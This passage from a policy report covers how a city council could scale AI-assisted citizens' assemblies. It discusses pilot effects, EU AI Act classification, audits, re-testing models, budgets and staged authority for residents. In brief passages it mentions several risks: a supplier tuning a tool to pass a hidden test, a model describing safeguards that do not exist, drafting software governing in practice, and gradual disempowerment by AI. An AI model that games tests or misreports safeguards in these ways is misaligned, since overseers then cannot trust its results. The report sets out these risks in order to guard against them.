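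Pilots also tend to get the best staff. When California cut class sizes across the state, it had to hire many inexperienced teachers, and the gains were much smaller than in an earlier experiment in Tennessee. When List and his colleagues opened a preschool near Chicago, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally apply to work in the district, so that the trial would test whether the curriculum worked without exceptional staff. The council could likewise have ordinary employees run half the tables after a day's training.

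New staff may also drop the parts of a process that made it work. Tennessee later gave money to its poorest districts for smaller classes, but the average class shrank only from 26 pupils to 25, and test scores did not improve. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend listing the essential components before expanding, and explaining to staff why each one matters. For the depot process, the list would include the separate check on small groups' comments and the published reply to every recommendation, both of which a department in a hurry would be tempted to skip.

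The pilot site may be unusual too. A reading programme that had shown promise had no discernible overall effect when researchers repeated it in five school districts in Oklahoma and Texas. The council should choose varied sites next, such as a district where many residents speak little English and one where few people trust the council, and it should choose them before it knows where the tool does well.

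Novelty could matter for AI, although it is not among the causes that List and his colleagues identify. People may try harder with an unfamiliar tool, and journalists may pay more attention to its first use. Fading novelty may partly explain why ratings of the AI's questions fell during the Finnish energy assembly. A council can check for a novelty effect by repeating its measurements the third time it uses the tool and including some participants who have used it before.

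Some effects appear only when many people use a programme at once. List and others gave a small group of Uber riders in Seattle a $5 discount, and the extra rides paid for it. When the company extended the offer to more riders, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell. Officials' time could run short in the same way. One assembly may get a careful reply because a senior official spends two weeks on it, but ten assemblies would compete for the same official. Before promising ten, the council could run three at once and count how many replies arrive on time.

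Finally, a good result may be luck. Suppose one in ten participation tools improves deliberation, and a trial passes 80% of the tools that work and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 tools, 8 of the 10 that work would pass, along with an average of 4.5 of the 90 that don't. A tool that has passed one trial therefore has only a 64% chance of working (8 / 12.5). If it passes a second independent trial, the chance rises to about 97%. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues advise governments to wait until the probability is at least 95%, which in this example requires a second successful trial.

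Publicity makes the problem worse, because people hear about the best results. If ten councils each tested a useless tool on 24 tables of eight people, the best of the ten results would, on average, show a benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations, and the supplier could truthfully quote that figure.

*Will It Scale?*, an article by Al-Ubaydli and List in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends dealing with these problems in the first trial. An ordinary trial compares no programme (option A) with the programme in ideal conditions (option B). Al-Ubaydli and List would add the programme under the conditions it will face later (option C). This costs more, and they concede that expensive trials may favour famous institutions. The depot council could add a cheap version by giving two of its seven tables the least experienced facilitators. Two tables would be too few to measure an effect, but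 they would show where the instructions are unclear.

### How the EU AI Act applies

In the European Union, quality standards for a council's tools might come from the AI Act, which reserves its strictest requirements for permitted systems to "high-risk" uses. These include AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or for influencing how people vote in one. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules for this high-risk category apply from 2 December 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

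The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the clause on elections. None of their examples is a tool for consultation or deliberation, so the classifications below are inferences from similar cases.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting residents' comments on the depot | Probably not | There is no election or referendum, and the tool only organises information |
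| Telling residents when and where to vote in a local referendum on the depot | Probably not | The information is neutral |
| Persuading residents to back the plan in that referendum | Yes | The purpose is to influence votes |
| An AI delegate that recommends how its owner should vote | Probably | It resembles an app that matches voters with parties |

The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, regardless of who uses the tool or what effect it has. A tool whose biased summary swayed a referendum would therefore not count as high-risk if its provider had intended it only to inform. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by a European pro-democracy organisation, welcomes the draft but finds its treatment of general-purpose chatbots unclear. A chatbot with no safeguard against giving voting advice might count as high-risk. If the council uses a chatbot during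 a referendum campaign, it should set it to refuse requests for voting advice.

EPD expects the Commission to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Under the draft, transparency duties apply even to a neutral election chatbot, and the depot chatbot should in any case tell residents that it is an AI. But if the sorting tool is not high-risk, the Act's high-risk rules will not require anyone to test whether it loses the van dwellers' comments, so the council has to set that requirement itself.

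### Staff, contracts and software

At least one council employee, not just the supplier's staff, must be able to run the audit. Weinberg recommends dedicated units whose audits determine whether a contract is renewed, but acknowledges that public bodies struggle to recruit and pay technical experts. A city of 200,000 could share an auditor with its neighbours. It should also keep its analysts in practice by having them sort a sample of comments by hand in every consultation. If they stop, after three years the council may have nobody on its staff who can tell when the software's themes are wrong.

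According to Weinberg, there is no established international standard or certification for AI tools used in deliberation. The contract therefore has to say what the council may inspect and what happens when a tool fails. It could include these terms:

> The council and its auditor may inspect the tool, its instructions and its logs at any time without charge. The supplier will give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, the instructions or the ranking rules, and will keep the old version running until the council approves the new one. The council owns all comments and labels and may export them in an open format. The supplier may not use residents' comments for any other purpose. The council may end the contract if the tool fails an audit, and will renew it only if the tool has passed one in the past year.

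A supplier that rents its model from an AI company may be unable to keep an old version running. To avoid this, the council could choose a tool that runs on a model with publicly downloadable weights and keep a copy of them.

Software that the public controls offers more protection if a supplier closes or changes its terms. The OECD reports that the ten highest-ranked platforms in a 2025 rating of participation software were all open source. Open code allows inspection, but somebody still has to do it. Polis is open source, and the bug that changed the order of its statements still lasted for 16 months. Councils that share a platform could jointly pay someone to look for such faults.

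The council should also list the tool in a public register, as the Dutch government has done with its algorithms since 2022. Residents who come across the tool in a later consultation could then see who is responsible for it and how to object.

### Re-testing after a model change

A tool in routine use will outlast several AI models. Each new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not, so an audit of the old version is weak evidence about the new one. The council should require each new version to pass the same test as its predecessor before it handles residents' comments. It should also repeat the test when the instructions change, or when the tool is used in a new language or on a very different subject.

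The test needs a fixed set of old comments that people have already sorted. For example, the council could keep 300, including all 40 from the van dwellers, and run both versions on them.

| Comments | Number | Correct, old version | Correct, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van dwellers | 40 | 34 (85%) | 25 (63%) |
| Everyone else | 260 | 236 (91%) | 251 (97%) |
| Total | 300 | 270 (90%) | 276 (92%) |

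The new version gets nine of the van dwellers' comments wrong that the old one got right, and corrects none. If the update were equally likely to fix or spoil one of these comments, nine failures and no corrections would happen only about once in 500 tests. A supplier could still present the update as an upgrade because the total improves, so the council should limit how far the score for each group can fall, for example to five points, and reject any version that exceeds the limit.

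The supplier should not see the test comments, because it could adjust the tool to pass the test. The council should add new comments to the test every year, since a new model may have been trained on old ones that the council published. It should never change versions during a consultation, because it could not then tell whether residents' concerns had changed or only the tool's labels had.

### Fixed costs and costs per participant

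Some costs rise with the number of participants. The Finnish energy assembly's fee of €200 per member came to at most €10,600 for 53 members. Konya and colleagues spent around $10,000 per policy to recruit roughly 1,550 people, or less than $7 a person. Neither figure includes organisers, speakers or evaluation, which cost about the same for 40 members as for 60.

An invented budget for the depot city shows why the difference matters:

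| Type of cost | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Once | €40,000 | Choosing the tool, legal advice, the first audit |
| Each assembly | €70,000 | Organisers, speakers, evaluation, re-testing |
| Each member | €800 | Fee, meals, travel, childcare, invitations, facilitation |

The first 50-member assembly costs €150,000, or €3,000 per member. The second costs €110,000, or €2,200 per member, because the council has already paid for the set-up. If AI facilitation saved €200 per member, the second assembly would cost €10,000 less, a saving of 9%. That is a quarter of the €40,000 the council saves by not repeating the set-up.

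AI can save more in open consultations, where the work grows with every comment. The British consultation in which 25 analysts needed three months for 30,000 responses works out at about 24 minutes per response. At €40 an hour, that is €16. If a tool halves the work, as Cambridge's consultation team estimated, it saves €8 per response. For *n* responses a year and a yearly cost *A* for the licence, audits and re-testing,

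net saving = €8 × *n* − *A*.

With *A* at €24,000, the tool breaks even at 3,000 responses, the number the depot consultation received. If five councils shared the cost equally, each would need 600. Comments on a depot are probably shorter than responses to a national consultation, so the real saving per comment would be smaller and sharing the cost would matter more.

The pilot's cost may understate or overstate the cost of routine use. *Will It Scale?* gives the example of Chinese lessons in Saudi schools. A small trial could use the few qualified teachers already in the country, but a national programme might have to pay others to move there. Similarly, a council may already know the two Polish-speaking facilitators it needs for a pilot, but not where to find twenty. By contrast, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a school behaviour programme that became cheaper per school as American states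 built up their own trainers and coaches.

A grant often pays for the first year. Before the grant runs out, the council should move the costs of each assembly, including audits and re-testing, into its ordinary budget. If the council pays only for the software licence, nobody will audit or re-test the tool.

### Whether institutions or tools are the constraint

In a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but that a lack of staff, audit capacity, sound procurement and suitable law holds them back. The OECD likewise lists "many pilots, little scaling" among the problems governments face, and Chwalisz and colleagues report that procurement procedures make experiments harder.

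Research on simpler innovations offers partial evidence about what moves a pilot into routine use. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities, most of them testing small changes to the wording or design of official messages. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of adoption. The best predictor was whether the city already sent the message before the trial, with changes to existing messages adopted more often than new messages. The same pattern held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to organisational inertia rather than money.

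These findings support Weinberg's claim that a good tool is not enough, but they offer less support for his remedy of hiring experts. A city's administrative capacity did not significantly predict adoption either, according to a policy brief by DellaVigna and colleagues, so hiring experts might not overcome inertia. But changing a letter takes much less expertise than auditing a language model, and capacity could matter more for auditing.

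Weinberg's claim about the tools is also too generous, given the errors that blind tests found and the tendency of AI summaries to underrepresent minorities. Current tools are good enough to sort comments under supervision, but it is not yet clear whether they can represent small groups fairly in routine use, with lighter checks. Some failures come from neither tools nor capacity. The German parliament, for example, had a specialised unit for citizens' assemblies until the parliament's president closed it.

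The research on US cities suggests that the council should attach the tool to something it already does, such as its yearly budget consultation, and, before the pilot begins, name the department that will take it over. Portugal is doing something similar by building its prototype, OnRecord, into the national participation platform. The OECD also recommends agreeing in advance how a successful experiment will expand.

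### What makes a process last

Permanent assemblies can grow without much help from AI. In 2020 the Basque Country in Spain had no citizens' assemblies. By 2025 it had both one-off and permanent ones at local and provincial level, and its climate legislation suggested a permanent climate assembly. McKinney and Chwalisz credit Arantzazulab, a democracy laboratory founded in 2020 that does research, connects organisers and helps public bodies set up assemblies. They think its shared governance, shared funding and physical premises probably contributed to its success. Both work with DemocracyNext, a partner of the laboratory, so their assessment is not independent. Five years is also too short to show that the assemblies would survive a hostile government.

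Arantzazulab gives assemblies a base outside any single administration. *Scaling Democratic Innovation* (Chwalisz and McKinney, 2026) argues more generally that permanence depends on such "civic infrastructure", which includes networks, legal frameworks, training and physical spaces.

A legal framework alone is not enough to secure routine use, since politicians in Brussels and Wallonia have stopped convening the committees their law provides for. Gdańsk's petition rule is stronger because the mayor cannot refuse an assembly once enough residents have signed.

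The depot council could combine these protections without giving any assembly more power over council decisions. Its standing rules could require one assembly a year and let residents demand another by petition. Only the full council could cancel an assembly, in a public vote with published reasons. An independent body shared with neighbouring councils could employ the organisers and the auditor. The rules should also fix the month when invitations go out, so that residents notice if none arrive.

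## Granting more authority in stages

To give residents more power over spending, the council would have to commit to carrying out what they decide. Otherwise, it could hold a budget assembly every year and still treat every plan as advice. The council can make this commitment gradually by using stage gates, which are conditions set in advance that a system must meet before it gets more authority.

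The argument for granting authority in stages has five premises. Some faults appear only when a system's decisions have real consequences. A narrow scope limits the harm those faults do. Success at one stage is evidence about the next. The host institution can take authority back. And without collective decision systems that include AI, a few people will make the big decisions about powerful technology. Each premise faces an objection, and several of these are good reasons to change how the stages work.

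### Authority for people and discretion for AI

A host can give people more authority in a process that uses AI, by binding itself further to their result, without giving the AI more discretion to act without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent's discretion by the role its user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats this discretion as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

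| | AI only transcribes and translates | AI drafts the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The council may ignore the plan | Residents write advice | Residents approve an AI draft as advice |
| The plan binds the council | Residents write a binding plan | Residents approve an AI draft, which then binds |

Residents' authority increases down each column and the AI's discretion increases across each row, so either can change while the other stays fixed. Community Notes moved across a row, since AI came to write more than half of the published notes while users' ratings still determined which ones appeared.

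Residents who approve a binding plan drafted by AI may have little real authority over it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that software which drafts and routes decisions can govern in practice while people keep the formal power, because approving a draft takes less time than checking it. It recommends deliberate delays and a right to audit what the system left out. The council could give members a list of the ideas the AI dropped and a week to read it before they vote.

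It also makes sense to keep the AI's role fixed while residents' authority grows. If both changed in the same year and the process failed, evaluators could not tell which change was responsible.

In November 2026, AI company leaders publicly disputed whether to hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, said some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both spoken against such a handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control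 over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Axios stood by its report. All three leaders publicly favour human control, but that leaves open whether company executives, governments or the public would exercise it.

People who build and study democratic tools also reject handing decisions over to AI. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, 57 participants used Polis to vote on 33 statements. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that they disagreed most with the one predicting that by 2036 people would be better off leaving decisions to AI agents, because people don't know what they want.

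### Some faults appear only when results count

A council that always keeps the final say can't learn whether its finance department would carry out a plan the department dislikes, or whether residents would accept a binding decision that goes against them. In the Seoul poll, participants agreed most widely with a prediction that real political incentives will defeat most of today's AI tools for cooperation. This is opinion, not evidence of failure, but many of the participants build such tools and had little reason to exaggerate the tools' weaknesses.

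One objection to granting authority in stages is that hosts may never let the results count. The governments that tried AI-assisted consultation asked only for advice, and *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) observes that most deliberative experiments have stayed small and rarely made institutions more responsive. It argues that AI cannot create democratic commitment where none exists, though it might help citizens organise and make them harder for institutions to ignore. Even the AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes such processes, acknowledges that politicians and companies have structural reasons not to give up power.

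A council could use stages to look open-minded while it postpones the next step indefinitely. To prevent this, the next stage should begin automatically once the process passes a gate, unless the council votes against it in public and gives reasons. The council has to agree to this rule, so residents' groups should ask for it before the first pilot, when the council most needs their cooperation.

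### A narrow scope limits the harm

If the city spends €400 million a year and lets an assembly control €1 million of it, the assembly can waste at most 0.25% of the budget. But the limit works only if someone adds up the total, since 40 departments that each hand over €1 million would put 10% of the budget at risk. Money is also a poor measure of some harms. Closing a night shelter might save the city €60,000 and leave 20 people on the street, so the remit should exclude plans that take an existing service away from a small group.

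A spending limit also doesn't protect civic skills, which automation may weaken. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that an assembly is valuable partly because members practise seven abilities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They call these "muscles" because people lose them without exercise. If AI does the hard parts, the city might get a good plan without the members getting any better at making decisions together.

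The test of whether people could still manage without a tool is based on the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between tools that strengthen a skill and tools that replace it. People who have trained with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one. In some Japanese assemblies, members use an app called Cartographer after each expert's talk to work out what they think and what they do not yet understand. Each table then reviews the answers together before the discussion starts. By contrast, when a group is given a language model's summary of its discussion as "what you said", members may lose the practice of working that out together.

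Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on AI and skills is still emerging, and that a tool that replaces one skill may help people develop another, as calculators did in mathematics. An assembly with 100 new members each year would reach 1,000 people in a decade, or 0.5% of a city of 200,000, so it could do little to raise or lower civic skills across the city. Facilitators and council staff are more exposed to any effect because they return every year.

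The council can therefore make participants' skills a condition for moving to the next stage. At the end of each assembly, every table could receive 30 unsorted comments on a new subject and have 40 minutes to find the main disagreements without AI. If tables that had used AI did worse than tables that had not, the council should reduce the AI's role before it gives the assembly more power. If there were few tables, the council would need to combine results from several years.

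### Success at one stage is evidence about the next

Members who write workable plans while the council can still refuse them will probably continue to do so when the council no longer can. But an assembly that resists manipulation at the earlier stage may not resist it later, because the reward for manipulating the assembly grows with its power.

Suppose a contractor would make €100,000 if the city built a particular playground. A campaign costing €4,000 would raise the chance that the assembly chooses it by ten percentage points. If the council follows the assembly's advice 30% of the time, the campaign's expected return is

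0.10 × 0.30 × €100,000 = €3,000,

so it is not worth running. If the plan binds the council, the expected return is €10,000 and the campaign pays. Years without manipulation at the advisory stage may show only that nobody had a reason to try.

A few years without a serious failure are weak evidence that an assembly is safe. If an assembly had a 63% chance of a serious failure each year, it would still have about a 5% chance of going three years without one (0.37³). The council needs tests that produce more observations. For example, it could pay security specialists to make 30 separate attempts to get a planted project funded. If the organisers caught all 30, the share of such attempts they miss would probably be below 10%.

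Such tests are particularly important for AI that writes a group's text. In an example assessment of the Habermas Machine, Ovadya and colleagues note that its robustness is "not fully tested" and that one very extreme opinion might influence the model more than other opinions do. Tessler and colleagues also list strategic behaviour and security among the open questions for real use.

Paid attackers may be less inventive than a contractor with €100,000 at stake, and a patient contractor could wait to attack until the assembly has real power. The council should therefore also reduce what a contractor can gain by manipulating the vote. It could limit the size of each project and choose the builder through a separate tender, so that winning the vote does not guarantee the contract. If these rules cut the contractor's expected profit from a successful vote to €30,000, the campaign would again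 return only €3,000.

### The host can take authority back

Granting authority in stages is safer than transferring it permanently only if the council can take it back. But residents would probably see that as a betrayal, and groups that had won money from the assembly would defend the assembly. A council might keep a failing process to avoid losing votes.

Making withdrawal easy creates the opposite problem. If the council can take power back whenever it dislikes a plan, the plans aren't binding. The rules need to let the council end the arrangement, but not as a way to avoid a particular decision.

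An expiry date makes ending the arrangement less of a public defeat. Ovadya and colleagues allow for decisions that bind an authority only for a fixed period, such as two years. The council could set the assembly's binding power to lapse after two budgets unless councillors vote to renew it. The expiry date should fall about six months after a council election, so that new councillors have time to study the results. When the binding power lapses, the assembly's plans should still take effect unless the council vetoes them on published grounds, so that a hostile council can't abolish the whole process by doing nothing.

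The city also has to remain able to do the work itself. If it dismisses the officials who planned neighbourhood spending, it may still have the legal right to take the decision back but no staff who can make it.

### Without such systems, a few people decide

The last premise concerns much larger decisions than those about playgrounds. The AI & Democracy Foundation warns that without better ways to make critical decisions, AI will lead to an immense concentration of power. Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom work at the foundation, give examples of decisions that might suit a democratic process, including what safety standard a model must meet before release, whether AI agents may take part in the economy, and how far companies may change models that many people depend on.

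A successful trial with a city budget would be only weak evidence that the public could make those decisions well. It can test whether a host keeps a binding promise and whether people on the losing side accept the result, but not how residents would handle secret technical information or a decision due within days. Companies and regulators would have to run their own trials, starting with less urgent questions.

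A more fundamental objection is that competition may push people out of decisions whatever formal powers they have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people influence them directly, for example by voting, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, institutions lose the second reason. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

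This can happen without any AI seizing power. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. At the Seoul workshop, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, put the odds of things going well at about one in five.

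The change could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, suggests that people will first compete with teams of people and AI, and that these teams could win even if their work reflects human values less well. For example, a city department that lets AI write its replies to residents could handle ten assemblies in the time another department needs for one.

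People disagree about how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment do not explain in enough detail the social mechanisms they depend on. Still, a council can't dismiss the pressure, because if it takes four months to approve a project, investors may prefer a neighbouring city that takes four days.

Kulveit and colleagues treat rules that limit AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more such rules cost, the stronger the incentive to avoid them. But their suggested remedies include faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes, which staged authority could help to develop. They add that giving people more direct control may not be enough, since AI could also shape what people want. In response to worries about speed, Ovadya and colleagues say that democratic processes can be slow but do not have to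 be. This is plausible for decisions that organisers can prepare for, such as a yearly budget or a planned model release, but less so for emergencies.

Staged authority is therefore at best a partial answer to gradual disempowerment. It can give people formal power and practice in using it, but one city cannot remove the competitive pressure, because that would take rules that apply to its competitors too.

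### Thirteen dimensions of quality

Ovadya and colleagues warn that taking on too much at once can backfire, so a council needs some way to judge when a process is ready for more power. Their framework has 13 dimensions of quality in three categories.

| Category | Dimensions | What evaluators want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Process quality | Representation, informedness, deliberation, substantiveness, robustness, legibility | Do members reflect the public, understand the issue and reason about it? Is their decision usable, hard to manipulate and open to checking? |
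| Delegation | Integration, ability to bind, commitment | Has the host made room for the result in its work? Can it legally bind itself, and has it promised to? |
| Trust | Awareness, participation, accountability, buy-in | Do people know about the process, take part and accept it? Does anyone hold the host to its promise? |

Separating the categories shows who has to fix a problem. An independent organiser can improve the process, but only the council can bind itself. The categories also affect one another, because a weak process with too much power is likely to cause a backlash and lose public trust.

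Evaluators use a Democratic System Card to describe how a system works on each dimension, assess it with guiding questions, and then judge the highest level of power it can be trusted with in that setting. Ovadya and colleagues complete a card for an imaginary British assembly in which 100 people deliberate for 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. The assembly does well on deliberation, but officials would still have to interpret its recommendations, and the government has promised only to respond. Even with more hours of discussion, the assembly would not be ready for binding power without more specific proposals and a different promise from the government.

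The Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map* describes a companion tool that shows what democratic processes still lack on each dimension. The online card has a template that a language model can fill in as a first draft. A council should have an independent evaluator check every answer, because a model can write a convincing description of a safeguard that does not exist.

The card contains no pass marks, so the council has to add them. The council should set a minimum score for each dimension it tests rather than a minimum average. A process that scored 5 out of 5 on twelve dimensions and 1 on robustness would average 4.7, and anyone willing to organise a campaign could still capture it.

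### A city budget in three stages

Suppose the city has a €10 million fund for neighbourhood projects and asks an assembly of 100 residents, chosen by lot, to plan how to spend €1 million of it each year. AI transcribes and translates the discussions and sorts ideas that other residents send in. Staff check the sorting, and members write the plan and vote on it. The sum and the AI's role stay the same at every stage, so that only the assembly's authority changes.

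| Stage | What happens to the plan | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Advice (L1) | The council replies to every item within 60 days and may decline any of them | At least one budget |
| Default adoption (L2) | Each item takes effect after 60 days unless the council vetoes it, with evidence, because it is unlawful, unsafe, over budget or outside the remit | At least two budgets |
| Binding share (L3) | The council carries out every item unless an independent panel rejects it on one of those four grounds | Two budgets, then the binding power expires |

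The council publishes the gates before the first assembly meets. The numbers below are illustrative, and another city might reasonably choose different ones.

| Dimension | Measure | To reach default adoption | To reach a binding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Gap between members and a random sample of residents on a question about spending | At most 12 points | At most 12 points, two years running |
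| Informedness | The AI's error rate on small groups' comments | No higher than human readers' | The same, two years running |
| Substantiveness | Items that officials can carry out as written | 80% | 90% |
| Robustness | Paid attacks that the organisers catch | 18 of 20 | 30 of 30 |
| Ability to bind | Independent legal opinion | Items can take effect by default | The council can commit the money for two years |
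| Commitment | Accepted items under way within six months | 80% | 90% |
| Buy-in | Residents who wanted a different plan but accept this one | 50% | 60% |

In a 100-member assembly, chance alone can produce a representation gap of about ten points, so many good assemblies would fail a much stricter limit. The condition on small groups follows Weinberg's rule for disqualifying tools. The legal opinion matters because the law may require the council itself to approve all spending. If so, the council might be able to set the money aside in its own budget vote and delegate the choice of projects, but its lawyers should confirm this before it promises anything.

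In the first year, members propose 12 items. Officials can carry out only eight of them as written (67%), because others, such as "better lighting in the north", have no location or cost. The process passes every other test but stays advisory for another year. The council adds a session in which engineers help members estimate the cost of their ideas. In the second year, officials can carry out 11 of the 12 items as written (92%). The council does not vote to stop the next stage, so default adoption begins.

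In the third year, the council vetoes a €90,000 footbridge after an engineer finds that the river bank cannot support it. The panel confirms that the evidence is sound, and the money goes to the next project on the members' reserve list. In the fourth year, the process meets all its conditions, but the council fails the test of commitment because only nine of the 12 accepted items (75%) are under way after six months.

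Slow delivery needs its own rule, because otherwise a reluctant council could block the next stage indefinitely by working slowly. It should delay the next stage for one budget, during which the council publishes a plan to catch up. After that, the panel decides whether the city can deliver a binding plan. In this example, the city catches up in the fifth year, and the assembly's €1 million becomes binding for the sixth and seventh years.

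When the binding power comes up for renewal, the council might raise the sum to €2 million or promise to call an assembly automatically every year, which would move towards L4. It should not do both at once. A larger sum makes manipulation more rewarding, so the process should pass the robustness test again before the council raises it.

### When to step back

The council should decide in advance which problems would lead it to reduce the assembly's authority. It should also match its response to the cause of each problem, because a fault in the software is not a reason to take power from residents.

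| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI drops a small group's main concern | Staff sort the comments by hand until the tool passes a new test; the plan still binds |
| The panel finds that a hidden campaign probably changed the vote on an item | Members vote again on that item; the rest of the plan still binds |
| More than 30 of the 100 members leave before the final vote | That year's plan takes effect by default, and the council regains its veto |
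| The process fails the same gate two years running | The assembly returns to the previous stage until it passes |
| The city's income falls by more than 10% | The €1 million shrinks by the same percentage as the council's other neighbourhood spending, and members choose what to cut |

The panel, not the council, should decide whether a trigger has occurred, and it should publish its reasons within two weeks. Residents' groups and opposition councillors should help appoint its members, because a panel chosen only by the council's leaders could end the assembly's power on their behalf. Stepping back should not cancel projects already under contract unless they are unsafe or unlawful.

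An unpopular plan should never be a trigger. If members spend €200,000 on a skate park that most councillors think is ugly, the council should build it, publish its objections and raise them when the binding power comes up for renewal.
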